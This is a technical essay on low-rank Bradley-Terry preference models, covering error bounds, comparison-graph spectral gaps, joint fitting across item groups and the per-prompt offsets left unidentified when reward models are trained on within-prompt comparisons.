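$$W\le 576\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\psi(2\alpha)}\right)\sqrt r\;\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\max\{d_1,\,d_2-G\}\log(2d)}{n}},\;\;\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{\gamma}}\;\frac{\log(2d)}{n}\right\}.$$

The paper's corollary has this form but leaves the constant unspecified, and 576 follows from the numbers in the theorem. When $n$ is large, the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the rank and to the larger of the number of people and the number of contrasts per person.

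The term containing the spectral gap $\gamma$ falls as $1/n$, so it matters only in smaller samples. Negahban and colleagues regard this term as a weakness of the analysis, because their simulations show no such effect even on graphs with tiny spectral gaps.

The result for approximately low-rank matrices assumes that the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power $q$ between 0 and 1, stays below some limit. The error then falls as $n^{-(2-q)/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. This rate is $1/\sqrt n$ when the matrix is exactly low rank ($q=0$), but at $q=1$ halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons.

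### A count for 300 people and 300 items

Take 300 people, 300 items in one group, and rank 4. The utility matrix has 90,000 entries but only $4\times600-16=2{,}384$ degrees of freedom, or 2,380 after centring. Without the low-rank assumption, each person would need at least 299 comparisons to link all the items, which makes 89,700 in total. In the upper bound, the corresponding quantity is

$$r\,\max\{d_1,d_2-G\}\,\log(2d)=4\times300\times6.40\approx7{,}700,$$

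or about 26 comparisons per person. This is only the scale on which the error starts to fall, because the bound multiplies the square root of $7{,}700/n$ by a large constant.

That constant is too large for planning a survey. With $\alpha=1$, every pair equally likely, and 51,000 comparisons, the bound on $W$ is about 2,300, but two centred matrices with entries between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than about 2 on this scale. We can use the theorem to see how the required number of comparisons changes with the number of people, the number of items and the rank, but not to calculate that number.

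I chose 51,000 because the theorem has an upper limit on the sample size:

$$n\le\min\left\{4\left(\frac{d_1}{\gamma}\right)^{2/3}\log(2d),\;\;64\,\max\{d_1,d_2-G\}^2\log(2d)\right\}.$$

In this example the two expressions come to about 51,000 and 36.8 million. The theorem uses the smaller as the upper limit on sample size, but the paper's later discussion of the same condition uses the larger. An upper limit is odd, since more data should help. Negahban and colleagues suspect that it comes from the proof, because in their simulations the error kept falling at the predicted rate however large the sample. Extra data can't invalidate the guarantee, because an analyst could discard the surplus and apply the theorem to the rest. But with a fixed set of people and items, the theorem does not prove that the error eventually goes to zero.

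### The lower bound and the claim of optimality

The lower bound concerns the best possible method, judged by its expected error on the rank-$r$ matrix in $\Omega_\alpha$ that is hardest for it:

$$\inf_{\hat\Theta}\,\sup_{\Theta}\;\mathbb E[W]\;\ge\; c\,\min\left\{e^{-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{rd_1}{n}},\;\;\alpha\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{r}{\operatorname{tr}(L_r^\dagger)}},\;\frac{d_2}{\sqrt{d_1\log d}}\right\}\right\}.$$

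Here $c$ is a positive constant that the paper does not compute, and $\operatorname{tr}(L_r^\dagger)$ is the sum of the inverses of the $r$ largest eigenvalues of $L$. The proof constructs many low-rank matrices that differ noticeably from one another but give almost the same choice probabilities. With too few comparisons, no method can reliably tell which matrix produced the data.

The main term is $e^{-\alpha}\sqrt{rd_1/n}$. The expression beginning with $\alpha$ is a cap, needed because bounding the utilities also limits how wrong an estimate can be. The printed cap is too high for very small samples. If $d_1=d_2=d$, it is at least $\alpha\sqrt{d/\log d}$, which grows without limit as $d$ grows, but setting every utility to zero gives a weighted error of at most $\sqrt2\,\alpha$.

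The paper also gives a sample size above which the main term applies, namely $d_1$ times the larger of $\operatorname{tr}(L_r^\dagger)$ and $d_1\log d/d_2^2$. For the example with 300 people, that is about 359,000 comparisons. The upper bound as printed permits at most 51,000, so by the paper's conditions the two bounds apply to the same samples here only under the looser limit of 36.8 million.

Negahban and colleagues conclude that their estimator is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If there are at least as many people as contrasts, both bounds contain $\sqrt{rd_1/n}$, and the upper bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\log(2d)}$, which is about 2.5 in the example. But if there are more contrasts than people, the upper bound contains $\sqrt{r(d_2-G)/n}$ while the lower bound still contains $\sqrt{rd_1/n}$. For 100 people and 10,000 items in one group, this widens the gap between the bounds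 by another factor of 10. The lower bound is probably the loose one, because a rank-$r$ matrix has roughly $r$ unknown numbers for every item and every person.

The claim also treats $\alpha$ as a constant, so it does not resolve the exponential difference between the bounds discussed earlier, and it concerns the weighted error, which can be small even when the utilities are badly wrong.

### How weak links amplify the error

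Write RMSE for the root-mean-square error in the centred utilities. Every non-zero eigenvalue of $L$ is at least $\gamma$, and the error matrix is centred, so

$$\text{RMSE}=\frac{\lVert\hat\Theta-\Theta\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_1d_2}}\;\le\;\frac{W}{\sqrt{d_2\,\gamma}}.$$

A small spectral gap therefore allows a large RMSE for the same weighted error. The diagonal entries of $L$ sum to 1, so its $d_2-G$ non-zero eigenvalues average $1/(d_2-G)$, and the smallest cannot exceed that average. With one group, the complete graph with all pairs equally likely reaches this maximum.

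Negahban and colleagues compare it with three other graphs:

- In a star, people compare one central item with each of the others.
- In a line, they compare only neighbouring items.
- In a barbell, they compare all pairs within each half of the items, and a single pair links the halves.

The table gives values for 300 items, calculated from the paper's sampling probabilities.

| | Compared pairs | Spectral gap | Largest possible RMSE divided by $W$ | Typical RMSE, relative to the complete graph |
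|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44,850 | 0.0033 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Star | 299 | 0.0017 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Line | 299 | 0.00000018 | 135 | 10 |
| Barbell | 22,351 | 0.00000029 | 106 | 6.2 |

The paper gives the spectral gap of the line and the barbell as order $1/d_2^2$, but its own sampling probabilities give order $1/d_2^3$, which strengthens the case against these graphs. The gap is exactly $(1-\cos(\pi/d_2))/(d_2-1)$ for the line, or about $\pi^2/(2d_2^3)$, and about $8/d_2^3$ for the barbell. Shah and colleagues also state $1/d^3$ for both graphs. Their Laplacian is twice as large, but this does not change the order.

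In the barbell, an estimate that is too high by 1 throughout one half and too low by 1 throughout the other has an RMSE of 1. Its weighted error is only about 0.0095, because one comparison in 22,351 involves the linking pair. Only about one in 6.7 million of all comparisons is a given person comparing that pair, so the estimator must also rely on other people's answers and the low-rank assumption.

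In a line, the errors in the gaps between neighbours add up along the chain.

The last column of the table describes ordinary sampling noise instead of the worst case. Suppose everyone shares the same utilities, the items are about equally good, and the sample is large. The errors in the utilities then have a covariance matrix of about $L^\dagger/(2n\psi(0))$, where $L^\dagger$ inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of $L$. This gives

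$$\mathbb E[W^2]\approx\frac{d_2-1}{2n\,\psi(0)},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{RMSE}^2]\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)}{2n\,\psi(0)\,d_2}.$$

The weighted error is the same for every connected graph, because the Laplacian in the error measure cancels the one in the covariance. The RMSE depends on the sum of the Laplacian's inverse eigenvalues, which is 100 times as large for the line as for the complete graph. Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error is proportional to this sum when each comparison gives a numerical margin, and they conjecture that the same holds when each comparison gives only a choice.

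### Why random utilities hid the problem

Negahban and colleagues simulated the four graphs with 300 people, 300 items, rank 4 and $\alpha=5$. They first drew the features of people and items at random. The weighted error was about the same on every graph, as expected. The RMSE was also about the same, even though the graphs' spectral gaps differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

The reason, which also made their test of the empirical Laplacian easy, is that two large random sets of items have similar average utilities. If one person's utilities have standard deviation $v$, the difference between her average utilities for two random halves of 150 items each has standard deviation $v\sqrt{2/150}\approx0.12v$, so ignoring the linking pair does little harm.

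They then shifted the average utility of one half relative to the other, and in a separate simulation made the averages rise steadily along the line. Both changes made the RMSE much larger on the line and barbell graphs than on the complete and star graphs. The weighted error was again no higher on graphs with a small spectral gap. With shifted halves, it was lower on those graphs, which the paper does not explain. A likely reason is that about half the comparisons on the complete graph cross between the halves, where utility differences are large and hard to measure, while almost none cross on the line or barbell.

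Anyone who simulates a planned survey should include systematic differences in utility between the sets of items that a weak link joins, because almost any connected graph would look adequate if the utilities were independent and random.

### Which pairs to compare

Shah and colleagues derive advice on which pairs to compare when everyone shares one list of utilities. The table gives their results for the squared error, summed over $d$ items, when $n$ comparisons are spread evenly over a graph's edges.

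| Graph | Order of the worst-case squared error |
|---|---|
| Complete, star, complete bipartite, constant-degree expander | $d^2/n$ |
| Hypercube | between $d^2/n$ and $d^2\log d/n$ |
| Two-dimensional grid | between $d^2/n$ and $d^3/n$ |
| Line, cycle, barbell | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ |

No graph can achieve an error of lower order than $d^2/n$. In a complete bipartite graph, people compare every item in one set with every item in another, but never two items from the same set. An expander has few edges per item, but no large set of items is linked to the rest by only a few edges. Closing a line into a cycle adds an edge but does not improve the order of the error.

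For small samples, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander in which each item has few opponents. Comparing every pair of 300 items once takes 44,850 comparisons, while comparing every pair in an expander with six opponents per item takes 900. The paper's simulations, which used normal noise instead of Gumbel noise, agree with the theory. The complete and star graphs had the lowest errors, even for utilities chosen to be difficult for those graphs, and the line and barbell had the highest.

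Negahban and colleagues also conclude that the complete graph is best for the RMSE and the star is close behind. However, the star is risky in practice because if people find the central item much better or worse than the others, the outcomes are almost certain and provide little information.

More generally, the advice assumes that all comparisons are about equally informative. When utilities are widely spaced, a line can be better than the complete graph because it chains together similar items, which has the advantage described earlier. With eleven equally good items, the estimated gap between the first and the last has a variance of $400/n$ on a line and $40/n$ on the complete graph. If the items are instead arranged along the line in order of utility, with neighbors 3 units apart, the variance is about $2{,}200/n$ on the line and at least $9{,}900/n$ on the complete graph.

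A small share of the comparisons is often enough to strengthen a weak link. In the barbell with 300 items, using 1% of all comparisons on the linking pair lowers the largest possible ratio of RMSE to weighted error from 106 to about 14. Spreading that 1% over 150 pairs, each joining a different item in one half to a different item in the other, lowers it to about 7. The second design is better because it does not depend on how accurately the data place two particular items within their own halves.

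When the items form separate groups, the same advice applies within each group, but the comparisons must also be divided between groups. If every pair within a group is equally likely to be compared, a group with $n_k$ items and a share $w_k$ of the comparisons has non-zero eigenvalues of $w_k/(n_k-1)$. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is largest when all groups have the same value, which means giving each group a share proportional to its number of contrasts, $n_k-1$. A shop with 400 phones and 100 cars should therefore use about 80% of its comparisons on phones. An equal split would make the spectral gap 38% smaller.

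### Rankings of several items

A ranking of $k$ items contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, or 435 when $k = 30$, but it counts as only roughly $k$ observations in the bound that Negahban and colleagues prove for rankings. Their lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. The theorem applies to rankings of at least 24 items drawn at random from a single group.

One can also split each ranking into pairs and treat the pairs as independent comparisons. Negahban and colleagues prove a similar error bound for this method, but in simulations with 50 people and 50 items it had a higher error than fitting the rankings directly. It was also slower, because the time to compute a gradient grows with $k^2$ instead of $k$.

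People can't reliably rank long lists, and Shah and colleagues cite a recommendation to show at most seven options at a time. They also prove that when people choose the best of a small, fixed number of options, the error falls with $n$ at the same rate as for pairs, and larger sets change only the constant factor.

### Fitting several groups together

Knowing someone's taste in cars can improve predictions about her taste in phones, and the error bounds show by how much. Suppose there are as many people as items, and the items form $G$ groups of equal size, with every pair inside a group equally likely to be compared. If we ignore logarithms and the dependence on $\alpha$, fitting all the groups together gives a squared weighted error of order $rd_1/n$, regardless of the number of groups.

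If an analyst fits each group separately, each fit has only $n/G$ comparisons. Its matrix has fewer columns but the same $d_1$ people, whose features it must estimate from scratch. The squared error in each group is then of order

$$\frac{r\,d_1}{n/G}=\frac{G\,r\,d_1}{n},$$

and averaging over the groups leaves it unchanged. Separate fitting therefore makes the error bound worse by a factor of $\sqrt G$. With four groups, matching the joint fit would take four times as many comparisons.

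The gain from fitting the groups jointly depends on the same features of people affecting choices in more than one group. If $r$ features affect choices in each group but no feature matters in more than one, the whole matrix has rank $Gr$. Replacing $r$ by $Gr$ in the joint bound gives $Grd_1/n$, the same as for separate fits.

Negahban and colleagues tested this with 360 people, 360 items, rank 4, $\alpha=5$ and 16,384 comparisons, or about 46 per person. As the number of groups increased, the error of the joint fit stayed roughly constant, while that of the separate fits rose, but more slowly than $\sqrt G$.

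One possible reason for the smaller gain is that fitting groups separately duplicates the features of people but not those of items. Four separate models therefore have 7,136 free parameters in total, 2.5 times the joint model's 2,864. If the error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, fitting four groups separately should raise it by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2, and fitting nine separately by 2.2 instead of 3.

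Joint fitting also had an advantage in the simulation because the same four features of people generated the utilities in every group. Real tastes in cars and phones may overlap much less. An analyst can check this by fitting the groups jointly and separately, then seeing which fit gives held-out comparisons a higher likelihood.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has obtained stronger guarantees, but for designs without separate groups. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, bound the largest error in any utility as well as the average error. They first estimate the probability of every choice for every person, with a penalty that favours a low-rank matrix of probabilities. They then convert the probabilities to utility gaps and average the gaps between each item and all the others.

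If the number of people is of order $d_2^2$, the number of comparisons each person must make does not grow with the number of people or items, apart from logarithmic factors. Fitting each person separately would take at least order $d_2$ comparisons per person. The older upper bound already gives a similar saving. Once there are as many people as items, it requires about $r\log(2d)$ comparisons per person, up to the constant and the factor for $\alpha$. The main advance of the newer result is that it bounds the error in every individual entry. It requires many people, since $d_2^2$ is 90,000 for 300 items.

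Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, apply the same idea to chatbots, with a row for each kind of task and a column for each chatbot. They fit a nuclear-norm estimate to one third of the data and extract the tasks' hidden features from it. They then re-estimate each chatbot's few coordinates using another third of the data, and each task's using the rest. If $m$ is the larger of the number of tasks and the number of chatbots, the largest error in any score is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the matrix.

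An entrywise bound matters for rankings because one badly estimated score can change which chatbots appear in the top ten. Li and colleagues show that if no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, only chatbots whose scores are within $2\varepsilon$ of the cutoff can be placed on the wrong side of it. They also report that when comparisons were scarce in Arena data with thirty chatbots and ten task categories, sharing information across tasks identified the top chatbots much better than fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each task.

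Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, drop the assumption that each item has a utility. They estimate a separate log-odds for every pair and require only that the matrix of log-odds be approximately low rank, so the model allows A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. The mean squared error in the estimated probabilities is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is now the typical number of opponents per item, and their lower bound matches this up to a constant. Halving the root-mean-square error therefore requires 16 times as many opponents per item, as in the older bound for approximately low-rank matrices at $q=1$.

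All three main theorems assume that every pair of items has a positive chance of being compared. Fan and colleagues assume each person samples all pairs at the same rate, Li and colleagues require every pair of chatbots to have nearly the same chance of being compared within each task, and Lee and Chen require similar rates for all pairs, of at least order $\log(m)/m$ for $m$ items. If nobody ever compares a car with a phone, all of these conditions fail, so the guarantees of Negahban and colleagues remain the relevant ones for separate groups.

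## Fitting a reward model when each prompt is its own group

Each item in a reward model is a prompt paired with a response. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt forms at least one group. With $N$ prompts and $K$ linked responses to each, the comparisons identify $N(K-1)$ independent score differences and leave $N$ offsets undetermined, one per prompt. The offsets therefore make up $1/K$ of the scores' degrees of freedom, which is half when annotators compare two responses per prompt and a quarter when they rank four.

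A prompt's responses can also split into several groups. If annotators judge four responses as two separate pairs, the prompt has two groups and two offsets. The same happens when a prompt appears twice in a data set with different responses each time, because no comparison links the first pair to the second.

Most preference data are about as sparse as possible. Sun, Shen and Ton note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that there are typically half as many comparisons as items, because annotators compare each response only once. If every response had its own free score, the estimated gap in every pair would go to infinity, because each pair has only one label. Reward models instead compute scores from features of the text, so one comparison can inform many others.

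### Which weights the comparisons reveal

The simplest case is a linear reward model,

$$r_w(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing the response and its prompt, and $w$ holds one weight per number. The features might come from the last layer of a language model, in which case there are thousands of them. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

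If comparison $t$ is between responses $a_t$ and $b_t$ to prompt $x_t$, the model's score gap is $w^\top z_t$, where $z_t=\phi(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_t,b_t)$. Fitting the model is therefore a logistic regression on feature differences. Changing the weights from $w$ to $w+v$ leaves every predicted probability the same exactly when $v^\top z_t=0$ for all compared pairs. To find such directions, one can compute the matrix

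$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n z_tz_t^\top .$$

The quantity $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the average squared change in the score gaps, so the null space of $\Sigma$ consists of the directions that the data cannot determine. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that $\Sigma$ becomes a graph Laplacian when there is one prompt and each response has its own indicator feature.

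A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic or language, has the same value for both responses, so it cancels from $z_t$ and the comparisons cannot identify its weight. A feature that could differ between responses also cancels if it has the same value for both responses in every compared pair.

In this example, a trivia question and a request for an essay have two responses each, and each response has two features: the number of correct facts and the length in hundreds of words. Both trivia answers have length 1 and both essays have length 4. The true weight on facts is 1. The table shows the scores for three possible weights on length.

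| | Facts | Length | Score if length weighs 0 | Score if length weighs −1 | Score if length weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Trivia 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Essay 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Essay 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| Chance that Trivia 1 beats Trivia 2 | | | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Chance that Essay 1 beats Essay 2 | | | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Chance that Essay 2 beats Trivia 1 | | | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

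Both feature differences are $(1,0)$, so the comparisons determine the weight on facts but not the weight on length. The three models make the same predictions for every comparison an annotator could make within a prompt, but very different predictions about how the essay compares with the trivia answer.

Suppose we add a third prompt with two equally accurate responses, one of 200 words and one of 100. Their feature difference is $(0,1)$, which makes $\Sigma$ invertible. If people pick the longer response 37.8% of the time, the weight on length is −0.5. The model then predicts that people prefer Essay 2 to Trivia 1 with probability $\sigma(-1.5)=0.182$, although nobody has compared an essay with a trivia answer.

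That prediction depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with this data. The weight on length comes from responses to one prompt, but the model applies it to responses of different lengths to different prompts. Suppose people value any essay 2 units more than the two features suggest, perhaps because they find essays more useful. The true gap between Essay 2 and Trivia 1 is then 0.5 instead of −1.5, and the essay wins 62.2% of the time, but every comparison within a prompt would look the same as before.

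If the true utility is $w^\top\phi(x,y)+C(x)$, comparisons within prompts may determine $w$ exactly but can never determine $C(x)$. A linear reward model sets $C(x)$ to zero by assumption. An invertible $\Sigma$ therefore means that the weights are identified within the model, but it is not evidence that scores are comparable across prompts.

### Error bounds for linear reward models

Zhu and colleagues analyse the linear model with $d$ known and fixed features. They assume that no feature vector is longer than some number $\ell$, that the weight vector is no longer than $B$, and that the weights sum to zero. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood weights satisfy

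$$\sqrt{(\hat w-w)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)(\hat w-w)}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\psi^2\,n}+\lambda B^2}$$

for any $\lambda>0$. Here $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\psi$ is the smallest curvature that the bounds on features and weights allow. The small number $\lambda$ is there because $\Sigma$ may have a null space, and it can be zero if $\Sigma$ is invertible.

With $\lambda=0$, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the score gaps of the compared pairs. Like the weighted error of Negahban and colleagues, it is unaffected by errors that cancel when one score is subtracted from another within the same prompt.

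The number of prompts does not appear in the bound. The main statistical benefit of features is that a new prompt adds data without adding unknowns, as it would in a model with a separate score for every response. The linear model's error therefore falls as $1/\sqrt n$ even if annotators see each prompt only once.

The bound is still loose at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.20. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, gaps can reach 2, and dividing by $\psi(2)=0.105$ gives 1.9 before multiplying by $C$. (For pairs, Zhu and colleagues print the curvature at $\ell B$, but two rewards of opposite sign can differ by $2\ell B$. Their theorem for rankings split into pairs uses the larger value.) The analysis also assumes fixed features, whereas the features in a real reward model change during training.

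Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero to make them identifiable. This works for a single prompt when each response has its own indicator feature, because the weights are then the utilities and the constraint simply centres them. The constraint does not generally centre each prompt's scores. With indicator features and $N$ prompts, it fixes only one of the $N$ offsets.

With other features, the condition can do harm. In the example with only the trivia and essay prompts, the weight on facts is 1, so the condition forces the weight on length to be −1. The fit would then give Essay 2 a 4.7% chance against Trivia 1, with no evidence for that figure. If the true weight on length is −0.5, the condition rules out the true weights. Adding a dummy feature that is always zero fixes this, because its weight can take whatever value makes the sum zero, but the unidentified directions remain.

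The second part of the analysis deals with these poorly known directions by being pessimistic. Let a policy be a rule for choosing a response to each prompt, and let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ chooses. Zhu and colleagues estimate the policy's value as

$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat w\;-\;b\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\rVert ,$$

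where $b$ is the right-hand side of the previous bound and $v$ is a fixed reference vector. This is the lowest value consistent with a confidence region around $\hat w$. The amount subtracted is large when the policy relies on features that the comparisons barely reveal.

The paper illustrates the reference vector $v$ with one prompt and two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them identifies only the second weight. If $v=0$, the first response has a component of 1 in the unidentified direction, so its penalty grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. If $v=(1,0)$, the shared feature cancels and the norm is at most 1.

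Their rule of thumb is to set $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. This works better for a single prompt than for many, because the features that cancel have different values for different prompts. It is safer to set $v$ to the average feature vector of one reference response per prompt. Then $\bar\phi_\pi-v$ is an average of differences within prompts, so every feature that depends only on the prompt cancels. If $v$ is badly chosen, a large unidentified part common to all policies dominates the norm. The penalty is then nearly the same for every policy and no longer discourages the risky ones.

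Pessimism also addresses a separate problem. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses where picking the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the number of comparisons $n$ is. The pessimistic choice's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

### Where a neural network's offsets come from

A neural network outputs a number for every response, even when no comparison links the prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the offsets that the comparisons leave free as a function $C(x)$ of the prompt. Something else must determine this function.

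In a linear model trained by gradient descent, each gradient is a weighted sum of the feature differences $z_t$, so training never changes the part of $w$ that lies in the null space of $\Sigma$. If the weights start at zero, every prompt-only feature keeps a weight of zero. If they start at random values, the prompt-only features keep those values, which give each prompt an arbitrary offset. Weight decay, which reduces the size of all weights a little at each step, would gradually shrink these weights toward zero.

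The offsets have no such simple explanation when the full network is trained, because every layer changes and an update for one prompt also moves the scores of others. They depend on the architecture, the random seed, the regularisation and the order of the data. A developer can measure part of this dependence by training the same model with several seeds. If the gaps within prompts are similar across runs but the prompts' average scores differ widely, the offsets are mostly accidental. Similar averages would be only limited evidence that the offsets are meaningful, since all the runs may share the same untested bias.

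Reward models can also differ in the gaps between their scores for responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. On summaries, the models with 3 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 71.4% on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Offsets cannot explain this, because all 16 responses answered the same prompt and so shared one offset within each model. The models differed on contrasts that the data could have determined but did not.

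### Does the reward converge up to one constant?

Sun and colleagues prove what they describe as the first convergence result for Bradley-Terry reward models based on neural networks. Their set-up takes a known embedding $\Psi(x,y)$, a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 that describes the prompt and response. The true reward is some unknown function of the embedding, and a network tries to learn it. The theorem requires four things:

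- The true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. A number $\beta$ measures how smooth, roughly by counting its bounded derivatives.
- Comparisons with an almost certain outcome are rare. Formally, the chance of drawing a comparison in which one side wins with probability below $t$ is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$.
- The network has weights no larger than 1, most of them zero, and its size grows with the data at a prescribed rate.
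- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

Under these conditions, the average divergence between the true and estimated choice probabilities goes to zero. Apart from logarithms and the depth of the network, it falls at the rate

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}} .$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=2$ and a ten-dimensional embedding, the exponent is $-4/14$, and halving this factor takes about 11 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 dimensions, it takes $2^{1025}$ times as many. So although the theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, it cannot explain why reward models work with the data developers have. An explanation would have to assume that the reward depends on far fewer dimensions or is very smooth.

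A corollary extends the result from probabilities to rewards by showing that, for most pairs of embeddings, the estimated difference in score approaches the true difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that the estimated reward converges to the true reward "up to an additive constant".

There may be one constant or one per prompt, depending on which pairs the average covers. They describe data in which both responses answer the same prompt, but note that the theory does not need this. If annotators also compare responses to different prompts, and those comparisons link all the items, there is one constant. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the theorem controls only gaps within prompts.

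For comparisons within prompts, the theorem's conclusion should read "up to a constant for each prompt", and nothing stronger can hold. Let $c(\Psi)$ be a smooth function that takes the same value for every response to a prompt, such as one that depends only on the topic. The rewards $r$ and $r+c$ can both satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and they give every within-prompt comparison the same probability. The data then have the same distribution under either reward, so no method can recover both rewards up to a single constant.

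The one exception is when two prompts have responses with the same embedding. The set-up assumes that those responses have the same reward, which links the two prompts even though nobody compared them. An embedding that kept only the quality of the answer would link all prompts in this way, but embeddings from language models usually retain the topic and language of the prompt. Any such link also depends on the assumption that equal embeddings mean equal value.

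### What the fit recovers inside a prompt

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, find a similar limit without assuming that people have utilities. They start from the distribution of the recorded data, in which each record contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. They show that the expected training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probability and the model's, averaged over the pairs that annotators compare. If some reward function fits all the true probabilities for these pairs, minimising the loss recovers those probabilities. The result covers only compared pairs, so it implies nothing about two prompts that no comparison joins.

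They also give a condition under which a Bradley-Terry model always fits. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the losing response from another, $p_-$, independently of each other. Then the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

reproduces the choice probabilities. If a prompt has two possible responses, with $p_+=(0.6,0.4)$ and $p_-=(0.4,0.6)$, the scores are 0.41 and −0.41. The first response beats the second with probability $0.36/(0.36+0.16)=0.692$, which equals $\sigma(0.81)$.

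The scores this formula gives depend on a choice of offset for each prompt, so they are not absolute. Both distributions must sum to 1 for every prompt, which fixes the average of $e^{r}$ under $p_-$ at 1. A prompt with two excellent responses and a prompt with two poor ones can have the same $p_+$ and $p_-$, and so the same scores. In their proof of the converse, Pukdee and colleagues rebuild the two distributions from a given reward and recover that reward with an extra term that depends on the prompt and cancels from every comparison.

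Their measure of how well the data link the responses also does not depend on offsets. It is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of reward functions in the model. The numerator is how much the two functions differ on the reward gaps between compared responses, and the denominator is how much their difference varies among responses to the same prompt. For a single prompt where each response has its own score, the measure is proportional to the spectral gap. For linear models, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a rescaled $\Sigma$ if the features are first centred within each prompt, which sets features that depend only on the prompt to zero. A high value implies accurate rankings within prompts, whatever the offsets are.

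In simulations with 16 items and a small neural network, Pukdee and colleagues varied how strongly the losing responses were skewed toward high or low scores. Extreme skew in either direction gave a low ratio and poor accuracy. But a high ratio did not guarantee good accuracy, and raising it helped only when the true scores were far enough apart.

If no reward function fits the true probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model, even the fitted reward differences between responses to the same prompt depend on how often each response is sampled. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves this in general. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.75. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three responses equal scores. If C almost never appears, nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, and the best fit scores A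 higher than B by about $\log 3\approx1.10$.

### Conventions for the zero point

Developers have dealt with free offsets in several ways. For InstructGPT, its 2022 language model, OpenAI added a single constant to the reward model's output so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. This shift leaves the other $N-1$ offsets as training set them.

Eisenstein and colleagues instead penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison. If the network gives the responses scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the loss for that comparison gains a term

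$$\eta\,(s_1+s_2)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Their printed formula adds this term to a likelihood that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero, so the sign there should be negative. Hugging Face's TRL, an open-source library for training language models, offers the same penalty as an option.

For a prompt with a single pair and freely adjustable scores, this penalty is exactly equivalent to group centring. If the scores are $s_1=m+\Delta/2$ and $s_2=m-\Delta/2$, the likelihood depends only on the gap $\Delta$, and the penalty, $4\eta m^2$, depends only on the midpoint $m$. Any positive $\eta$ therefore makes the best midpoint zero without affecting the gap. An ordinary penalty on $s_1^2+s_2^2$, which equals $2m^2+\Delta^2/2$, would also shrink the gap.

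With more than two responses to a prompt, the two penalties become more alike. For the three phones in the running example, with unlimited and equally frequent comparisons of all three pairs and $\eta=0.01$, the best scores shrink from 1, 0 and −1 to about 0.95, 0 and −0.95. The midpoint also moves if some responses appear in more comparisons than others, because the penalty then centres the average score weighted by number of appearances. For example, if people compare Phone X with each of the other two but never compare Phone Y with Phone Z, Phone X would score 0.75 instead of 1, ignoring the shrinkage.

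The zero point also depends on which responses developers happened to sample. Phone X has a true utility of 5, but centring gives it a score of 0.5 if it is compared only with Phone Y and 1 if it is compared only with Phone Z. Car A has a true utility of 2, but it gets 0.5 if it is compared only with Car B, the same score Phone X gets against Phone Y.

When a network is trained on many prompts and one language model writes both responses to each, the penalty pulls the average score of that language model's responses towards zero on each prompt. A score then measures how much better a response is than the language model's typical answer to the same prompt. If the language model writes good poems and bad proofs, a mediocre proof may score higher than a decent poem because it is measured against a lower standard. Retraining on responses from a better language model would move the zero point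 by different amounts for different prompts.

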